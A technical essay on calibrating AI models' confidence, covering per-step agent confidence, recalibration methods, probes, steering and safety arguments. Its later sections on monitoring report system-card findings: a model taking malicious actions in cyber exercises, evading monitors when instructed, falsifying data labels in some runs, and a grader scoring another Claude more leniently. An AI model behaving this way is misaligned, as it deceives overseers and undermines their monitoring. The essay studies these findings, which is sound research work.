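An agent may make dozens of calls before it finishes a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibrated confidence in each step does not determine the agent's chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an agent is 98% confident in each of 20 steps and each step has a 98% chance of being right, so its confidence is calibrated. If any wrong step makes the task fail, 67% of runs succeed when errors are independent, but 98% succeed when all the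 errors fall in the same 2% of runs.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, as they searched the web to answer difficult questions. The models used up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure based on token probabilities. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60.

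This ranking of signals is the reverse of the ranking in the medical exams. One possible reason is that an agent can report what it has found, such as a page that confirms its answer. Another is that the token measures covered whole steps rather than a single answer letter.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs. Low confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be correct if the agent is about to try another. In command-line tasks, where earlier actions limit later ones, agents changed direction less often and the AUROC halfway through was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 in three models.

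Calibration remained poor despite the good final ranking. Halfway through the web tasks, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. At the end, mean confidence was still 65%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its agent benchmarks, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66.

The strong final ranking did not appear in a study of software repair. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 programming tasks, and then a fresh copy of each model judged the finished work.

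| Model | Mean predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, these AUROCs have margins of error of more than 0.10 in either direction. The judges could read the code but not run it, whereas Li and colleagues' command-line agents saw the output of their own commands and reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. Access to test results may therefore matter more than the choice of model. Asking the judge to look for bugs lowered GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but its confidence fell about equally for successful and failed work, so discrimination did not improve.

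In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, except among Claude models. Training on outcomes may help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent for confidence that matched the eventual result of the task. In three simulated environments, the AUROC of its confidence at each step rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

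## Moving a fitted correction to a new model or task

The web-search agents in the previous section ranked their finished answers well but were far too confident. Developers can correct overconfidence by fitting an adjustment to answers labelled right or wrong. When they later change the model or the task, they can either reuse the adjustment or refit it on new labelled answers. Papers often call both of these generalisation, but a method that works when refitted may still fail when developers reuse the old fitted numbers.

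### Temperature and Platt scaling

The two simplest corrections work on the log-odds of a confidence c,

L(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The corrected confidences are

temperature scaling: σ(L(c) / T)

Platt scaling: σ(a · L(c) + b)

As in the first section's example, temperature scaling with T = 2.5 turns a confidence of 95% into 76%. Platt scaling with a = 0.4 shrinks the log-odds by the same factor, then adds b. With b = −1, the 95% becomes 54%.

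If T and a are positive, both maps are increasing, so they keep the answers in the same order and cannot change AUROC. Any set of answers that could be selected with a threshold before the correction can still be selected with one afterward. The correction lets readers interpret the scores as probabilities, but it doesn't help them find the wrong answers. Isotonic regression, a third method, fits a step function that never decreases, and it can create ties by mapping different scores to the same step. In Shen's tests of eleven small models, it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

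Temperature scaling also has a limit that Platt scaling does not. Suppose all of a model's confidences are above 50% but it is right less than half the time. Positive log-odds stay positive when divided by any positive T, so every corrected confidence is still above 50%. Since ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy,

ECE ≥ mean corrected confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

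for every T. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best T ran up to its maximum of 100. The paper states that all eight ended within one percentage point of the floor, but by its own table only five did, and the others were 1.5 to 3 points above it.

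Platt scaling avoids the floor because b can push confidences below 50%. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on ARC, ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. But the model's AUROC was only 0.516, and Platt scaling had in effect assigned nearly every answer about a 25% chance of being right. A deployer could conclude from these confidences that the model shouldn't be used, but couldn't use them to decide which answers to keep.

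### Sharing one temperature

Shen tested how far models and tasks can share a temperature, using the 14 combinations for which the search found a suitable temperature. The first row below shows the uncorrected results, averaged over those 14 combinations.

| Correction | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.224 |
| One temperature for everything | 0.157 |
| One temperature per test | 0.155 |
| One temperature per model and test | 0.072 |

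A single shared temperature achieved a little under half of the possible improvement. Shen concludes that knowing the task adds almost nothing and that knowing the model halves the error. But Shen did not try one temperature per model. The last row adds the model and the combination of model and test at once, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. The task clearly matters once the model is fixed. The best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Using the TruthfulQA temperature on ARC would turn a stated confidence of 95% into 58%, although the model was right on 88% of ARC questions.

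A change in accuracy is enough to cause such a failure. Suppose a correction is perfect on one task, and that on a new task the model is wrong more often but its confidence is distributed as before among its right answers and among its wrong ones. AUROC stays the same. By Bayes' theorem, however, the log-odds of every corrected confidence should now change by

L(new accuracy) − L(old accuracy)

If accuracy falls from 87.9% to 69.2%, as it did for this Qwen model between the two tests, the change in log-odds is −1.17, and an answer labelled 90% should be labelled 74%. In this idealised case, the ranking transfers perfectly but every confidence score is too high, and adjusting b alone would correct them all. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal states in one language and used them unchanged in another. Calibration carried over best between languages in which the model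 was about equally accurate, which is consistent with this.

### Thresholds and certificates

A deferral threshold is also a fitted number. Shen's procedure chooses one from 200 labelled questions and certifies that the share of wrong answers among those accepted stays within a budget. Suppose a threshold accepts n of the 200 answers and k of these are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate r at which so few errors would be a rare piece of luck:

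Pr(at most k errors in n answers, each wrong with probability r) = δ

With δ = 0.05, the true error rate exceeds the bound for at most 5% of the samples one could draw. Each additional threshold tried is another chance for the bound to fail, so Shen divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, a model whose 200 answers are all accepted can make at most 24 errors and still meet a budget of 20%, or at most eight for a budget of 10%.

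With a 20% error budget, three of the 22 combinations received a certificate: Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters on both tests and with 7 billion on ARC. On TruthfulQA, the certified threshold accepted 43.6% of the larger model's answers, and 14.2% of those were wrong. With a 10% budget, no combination received a certificate. A model can meet the budget and still receive no certificate. This happened to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on ARC, where it got 89.2% of the test questions right, so accepting all its answers would have met the 20% budget. More labelled questions would make this less common.

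The certificate holds only if new questions come from the same source as the 200. When Shen chose thresholds on ARC and used them on TruthfulQA, all five models shown exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. For four of them, the threshold accepted more than 95% of the answers, so the excess came almost entirely from the higher error rate on a harder test. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the threshold accepted only 14.4% of the answers, and about half of those were wrong. Fitting a separate temperature for each test reduced the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. The 8-billion-parameter Llama still exceeded the budget by about 30 points, because its confidence hardly separated right from wrong answers.

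A coverage guarantee can fail on new data even when the scores behind it transfer well. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used language models as judges to estimate Elo ratings, which rank chatbots by their wins and losses against each other. It also fitted intervals meant to cover the human-based rating 90% of the time. Reusing the fitted score map on two other collections of comparisons barely increased the average error, from 23.0 to 23.9 rating points and from 32.0 to 32.3. Reusing the interval width lowered coverage to 71% and 82%, and using new human ratings raised it to 94% and 95%. These figures exclude Qwen judges, for which the method had failed.

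### Correctors designed for reuse

A reusable correction might work better if it could measure how overconfident the new model is. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, trained such a corrector on three models and ten classification tasks. It compares the model's predictions for labelled examples in the prompt with their labels, then adjusts the model's confidence in its final prediction. The researchers applied the corrector unchanged to four other models on new tasks, eight for the open models and four for Gemini. The table gives mean ECE with randomly chosen prompt examples.

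| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to each prompt's examples | Reused corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

This is good evidence that a fitted corrector can work unchanged in new model families. It does not contradict Shen's results, because the corrector receives new labels with every prompt. A plain temperature fitted to the same labels achieved more than half of the improvement in every model. Giving the corrector a numerical representation of the question's text raised its mean ECE on new tasks from 0.054 to 0.085, presumably because it learned which of its training topics were hard.

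In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that needs no labels from the new model. They fine-tuned a small model on 32,419 answers from seven models to judge whether an answer is right, given the question and the answer. AUROC was 0.862 on new answers from those seven models and averaged 0.814 on 13 models absent from training. Calibration did not carry over, with a pooled ECE of 0.259 on the four unseen models used to test recalibration. Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers lowered it to 0.076. Ranking had also transferred better than calibration when the general predictor of Xiao and colleagues was moved from MMLU to TriviaQA.

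Even the ranking transferred well only when the training data included weaker models. When Hayes and colleagues trained on the four strongest models alone, mean AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding three weaker models raised it to 0.814. The predictor's input also includes the benchmark's name, which is a clue to how hard the question is. On models seen in training, removing both the benchmark and model names lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. AUROC could therefore be lower on a deployer's own questions, which belong to no benchmark.

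A corrector may transfer more easily between versions of one model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence predictor alongside a model and moved it between three stages of the model's training. AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89, and ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. On models trained with RLCR, the calibration reward described earlier, the predictor helped at an early stage but less consistently later.

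### Probes on internal states

Probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, depend on the model much more than a temperature does. Two models can differ in how many internal values they have and what each value represents, so researchers normally fit a new probe for each model. They can still test whether a probe works on a new task with the same model.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a single answer whether ten sampled answers would have high semantic entropy, which requires no answer key. On the question sets used for training, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On question sets left out of training, their AUROC was higher than that of the correctness probes by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers and by 0.02 to 0.06 for full sentences.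 A probe trained on correctness may learn which topics a model handles well, which helps little when the topics change. The finding held in every model tested, but each model had its own newly trained probe. Sampling ten answers still worked better, but took roughly ten times the compute.

Probes can lose their advantage over simpler measures when conditions change. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on ordinary tool use and tested them under attack, using two Qwen2.5 models and one GLM model. The probes did not consistently beat entropy, token probability or agreement among samples. Under one kind of attack, all the simpler measures did better than the probes on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

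### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to study why stated confidence is so uninformative. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts. Another probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too, so the result shows that the two signals share little but doesn't show that training pushed them apart.

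The researchers also report that the relationship reverses when the model solves a problem while rating its confidence. The cosine between related directions fell as low as −0.63 under a prompt asking for both, compared with +0.26 at one layer under a prompt asking only for confidence. They call this contamination by reasoning, but written reasoning cannot have caused the reversal, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they measured the internal states before the model had written anything.

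They then changed what the model stated by adding a vector v to its internal state h as it wrote:

h′ = h + α · v

The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states when it stated high and low confidence on the same question. It was calculated on mathematics problems and applied unchanged to other questions. On MMLU, varying α from −0.75 to 0.75 moved mean stated confidence from 4% to 76% in Llama and from 8% to 86% in Mistral, but only from 58% to 69% in Qwen.

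Steering vectors from the base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions of all three, but the size of their effect was uneven. In the tuned Llama, α = −0.25 lowered confidence from 88% to 86%, while α = −0.5 lowered it to 39%. A steering strength that produces a given confidence in one model can't be relied on to produce it in another.

Neither transfer test measured whether steering made confidence more accurate. To measure that, Miao and Ungar fitted everything separately for each base model on mathematics problems. A probe estimated the chance of success on each question, and a fitted curve gave the α needed to make the model state that estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The method therefore works in three families at about 7 to 8 billion parameters when it is refitted to each model. A developer who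 has the probe could also show users its estimate directly, and would need steering only if the model itself had to state the figure.

### Prompts

A prompt is the easiest correction to reuse, since it needs no access to the model's internals. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that ask a model to reflect on its own certainty and hedge accordingly. Across 19 models and ten datasets, they measured whether hedging matched a model's consistency, meaning how rarely new samples contradicted the original response. Their score gives equal weight to every level of consistency, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without special prompts, most models scored about 0.5 or less.

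Using the same reflective prompts for every model and dataset raised the average score of instruction-tuned models by up to 0.30, and differences in wording hardly mattered. This is probably the clearest case in which a fixed correction transferred widely without new labels.

But the prompts make the model's wording agree better with its own consistency, not with the truth. By this measure, a model that repeats the same misconception in every sample should sound certain. In most settings, the measure's correlations with ECE and Brier score were below 0.25 in absolute value. Two existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy lowered this measure sharply, mainly because they changed the confidence estimates without making the wording less certain. A deployer could therefore adopt the prompts for clearer communication but would still need labelled answers to set a deferral threshold.

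### Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained the model itself. Let qᵢ be the probability it gives to stating i% confidence, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their loss is the expected Brier score of the stated number:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/100)²

As with RLCR, the model does best by stating the confidence figure closest to its true chance of being right. Researchers trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and tested each on four other question sets, covering mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and misconceptions.

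| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | Mean ECE, other sets | Mean AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Each trained model transferred in part to new tasks. Discrimination also improved, which temperature or Platt scaling could not have achieved. Only the training method transferred across models, and it did not work equally well on all of them. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on new questions from HotpotQA. The researchers also trained a Llama model to score GPT-4o's answers. Its scores had a mean ECE of 0.097 over the five sets, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Because this scorer had learned from GPT-4o's answers, the result doesn't show that a trained scorer would work on a model whose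 answers it hadn't seen in training.

*CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. It likewise found that training on mathematics improved calibration on science and trivia questions but left some miscalibration.

Small changes to the training data can make such a recipe fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a test on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model answered each training question ten times, and the number of right answers set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. After fine-tuning, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. The filter removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could do well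 in training by always stating high confidence.

In an unplanned step, Cacioli then dropped the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format cannot explain the gain. Accuracy was again about 50%. The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Cacioli describes this as compressing the agreement among ten samples, which has an AUROC of 0.999, into one stated number. But that AUROC comes from counting samples that match the answer key, so no deployed system could use such a signal.

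On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the same fine-tuned model's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. A gain that large is more likely to come from the new, shorter answer format than from better knowledge, but the control has too few readable responses (66 of 498) to confirm this. Cacioli ran the experiment on one model with one random seed and presents the successful version as exploratory.

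## What safety arguments can rest on calibration

A model's confidence matters for safety only when a decision depends on it. Four common safety arguments involve such a decision, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The system defers when it is unsure, so few errors get through | Discrimination, and a threshold that is valid for this model and task |
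| Users can tell from a stated percentage how far to trust an answer | Calibration on each user's own questions |
| A model that grades or monitors other models reports usable probabilities | Calibration on rare cases |
| Later models will be safer because calibration improves with scale | A trend that outlasts changes in training |

### Deferring when unsure

Most models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at least slightly better than chance, so deferring the least confident answers usually removes some errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, measured how many, using the keep-or-withdraw test mentioned earlier. After each of 524 questions in six areas, 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw their answer and whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was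 92.7% on all the questions, 96.7% on the 70% it was most confident about, and 98.7% on the top 30%.

The last figure comes from about two errors in 157 answers, so the true error rate could be nearly 4%. A four-level score also produces many ties, so the selection of answers in the top 30% may be partly arbitrary. Ties could explain why the smallest Gemma model's accuracy seemed to rise from 60% to 81% in its most confident tenth, although its AUROC was only 0.48.

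DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% overall to 11.3% in its most confident tenth, because it withdrew 82% of its answers and nearly all of those were right. Swapping the "keep" and "withdraw" labels would raise its AUROC from 0.03 to 0.97, far higher than any other model's. The model or the scoring software may have confused the two, especially as R1's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.77 in Cacioli's atlas. Whatever the cause, a system that relied on these responses would have shown users mostly wrong answers, and testing it on a few dozen labelled questions would have revealed the problem.

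The 14 models that passed Cacioli's screening had a mean AUROC of 0.62, but several were near or below chance in at least one area. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 in one area and 0.49 in another. The deferral argument can therefore hold for a particular model on a particular kind of question, but passing an overall test does not show that it holds in every area. Even where it holds, a threshold will miss the wrong answers that a model repeats with full confidence.

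### Trusting a stated percentage

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated over all users and still mislead many of them. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. Two thirds of its questions come from users asking about easy topics, where it is right 95% of the time, and one third from users asking about hard topics, where it is right 80% of the time. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But users asking about hard topics get twice as many wrong answers as the stated confidence implies, and they cannot tell this from the number.

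Real models often behave like this, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. A hospital could measure the gap on its own cases and correct for it. People who ask about their own symptoms have no labelled answers to check against, so they depend on someone else having tested similar questions.

### Grading and monitoring other models

Most of the actions a monitor scores are harmless, which makes its probabilities hard to check. If one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that assigns every action a 0.01% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. A useful monitor has to be calibrated on the few actions it rates as risky, where there is the least data.

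Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its flags are right. In deployment, suppose 100 of every million actions are dangerous. The monitor flags 90 of these along with about 10,000 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Its discrimination is the same in both settings, but the probability of danger it assigns to a flagged action, if fitted on the test set, is too high in deployment by a factor of more than 100. The deployer could correct it only by knowing how rare dangerous actions are.

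OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how scarce real cases can be. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor rate its misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 tasks a rating of 3 and none a rating of 4. OpenAI adds that level 4 has only appeared as a false alarm or in artificial tests. Without a genuine case, nobody can measure how well the monitor detects level 4 behaviour in real use.

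Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, checks graders for favouritism. Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts of unacceptable behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another Claude had produced them. This bias is small, but the test only compares two scores for the same transcript, so it does not show whether either is right. Models also tend to find the same questions hard, so a grader may be confidently wrong about the same things as the model it grades.

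### Expecting improvement with scale

The evidence that later models will be better calibrated is weak. In several model series, calibration error fell with size mainly because accuracy rose, and post-training can undo or reverse a trend found in base models. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its paper of the same name, attributes invented answers partly to tests that count right answers and do not reward a model for admitting uncertainty. It concludes that greater scale alone will not solve the problem.

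A model that knows more is not necessarily more willing to decline to answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the previous Claude generation, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how rarely a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often on this test than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57, about the same as its predecessor's.

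An unchanged net score can hide a change that matters for safety. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability c of being right is worth on average

c − λ(1 − c)

which is positive only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A net score sets λ to 1, so it rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If one model gives 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones and declines 20 questions, its net score is 60. Another model that gives 78 right answers and 20 wrong ones and declines two questions scores 58. But if an error costs nine times what a right answer earns, the totals are −20 and −102.

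### What developers' safety documents claim

The leading developers rarely make these arguments explicitly. OpenAI opens its card with seven main safety points, on topics such as cyber capabilities, misuse, alignment and monitoring, and none is about calibration. The section on hallucinations reports how often Astra makes factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, but not how often it declines to answer or whether its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI does count overstated confidence as misaligned behaviour, usually of low severity.

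Anthropic's factual test separates right, wrong and declined answers, so it comes closer to measuring deferral, but it does not measure calibration. The company's overall risk assessment draws mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities, audits of behaviour and monitoring. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty. A calibrated model, in this sense, expresses appropriate uncertainty and does not guess when its confidence is low. Google publishes less. When Mashable asked why the Gemini cards had no data on hallucinations, a Google spokesperson said that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort.

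Evidence that calibration transfers poorly therefore only slightly weakens these developers' published safety cases. It matters more for products that implicitly rely on a model's confidence, such as an agent that decides when to ask for help.

### Whether confidence governs action

A model can express doubt and still act as if it had none. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under the scoring rule above, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines).

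The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. For the last column, the researchers themselves applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence.

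| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the threshold from outside improved the scores of all ten models, but they remained below zero, the score for declining every question. The answers that passed the threshold therefore still lost points overall. The models' ECEs on this test were at least 0.47, which makes any threshold on stated confidence unreliable. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right more often, the outside threshold also improved every score, and nine of the ten models scored above zero when averaged over all penalties.

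Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the strategic ability to act on their uncertainty. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told models to provide their best answer. A second version also told them to decline when they were not confident enough. This had little effect, but the prompt still asked for a best answer.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence without telling them that they could later withhold their answers. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In the main experiments, the models withheld between 4% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and question set, and always withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones.

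Stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability showed no reliable difference. Such a gap can arise trivially. If a model commits to every answer above 50% confidence, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a readiness to commit that does not come from evidence for the answer. This inference assumes that token probability captures most of that evidence, which is doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability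 in four of seven comparisons.

Similarly, a probe of Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after it answered predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

A model can be more willing to commit to answers it rates highly, as Kumaran found, and still fail to raise its threshold for answering when errors become more serious, as Wang and colleagues found. Developers can avoid the threshold problem by applying the threshold in software. The link between confidence and commitment is harder to work around if stated confidence is the only signal available, because a high figure may mean that the model will stand by its answer rather than that the answer is right.

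### Guarantees and the cases they cover

Statistical guarantees can make a threshold more trustworthy, but they apply only to cases like those used to set it. Conformal prediction, a common method, can set a threshold from 99 labelled questions, for example. Each correct answer gets a score for how implausible the model rates it, and the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new question, the method returns every possible answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

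If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So the returned set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated. If new questions are harder, their right answers will tend to have higher scores, and the guarantee no longer holds. Shen's certified thresholds failed for the same reason on a harder test. The 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage can be much lower in one subject.

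A small change to a prompt can make test cases unrepresentative. In simulated cybersecurity exercises reported in OpenAI's card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A monitored model can also affect which cases its monitor sees. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

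### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester checks n independent answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were r, the probability of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below r, this probability must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% requires 299 answers without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. With one error, the 1% target requires 473 answers, and with two errors it requires 628. A system that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error.

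When a system defers on some questions, only the answers it accepts count. If it accepts 30% of its answers, the tester needs about 1,000 labelled questions to collect 299 accepted ones. A new model or task restarts the count, because the old answers no longer come from the system in use. A company with five kinds of task and four model updates a year would need 5,980 accepted answers a year to show error rates below 1%, and 59,900 to show rates below 0.1%.

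Results from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, show why the count must restart even after a seemingly minor change. In a simulated research task described in OpenAI's card, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the formula above, its falsification rate was below 0.015% with 95% confidence. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%. That is more than ten times the earlier upper limit, which was valid only for the prompt with the explanation.

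### When local validation is enough

Engineers can reply that local validation is routine. They retest other components when conditions change, and a few hundred labelled cases often cost little compared with developing a product. A confidence signal can also be useful without being perfect. Sonnet 4.6 would get 73 of 1,000 answers wrong at the accuracy it showed in Cacioli's test. If a reviewer corrected every error among the 300 least confident answers, about 23 wrong answers would remain, compared with about 51 if the reviewer corrected the errors in 300 answers chosen at random.

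This reply is enough when the deployer can label enough cases from actual use, errors are tolerable and reversible, and the deployer uses the model's confidence to add review to a system that would otherwise have none. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails could meet all these conditions. It would not need calibration to transfer from another model, because it could measure its own system's error rate and repeat the test after each update.

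The same signal can make a system less safe if it replaces an existing safeguard. Suppose a reviewer checks and corrects all 1,000 answers, and the company uses confidence to cut the number reviewed to 300. This leaves 23 errors uncorrected, and the company has to show that they are acceptable, including any that the model makes with full confidence.

Local validation is hardest for rare and severe failures. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a tester would need to label about three million actions from ordinary use to find 299 dangerous ones. Artificial examples are easier to collect, but they may differ from the dangerous actions that occur in deployment. For such failures, developers need safeguards that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as requiring a person to approve every irreversible payment.
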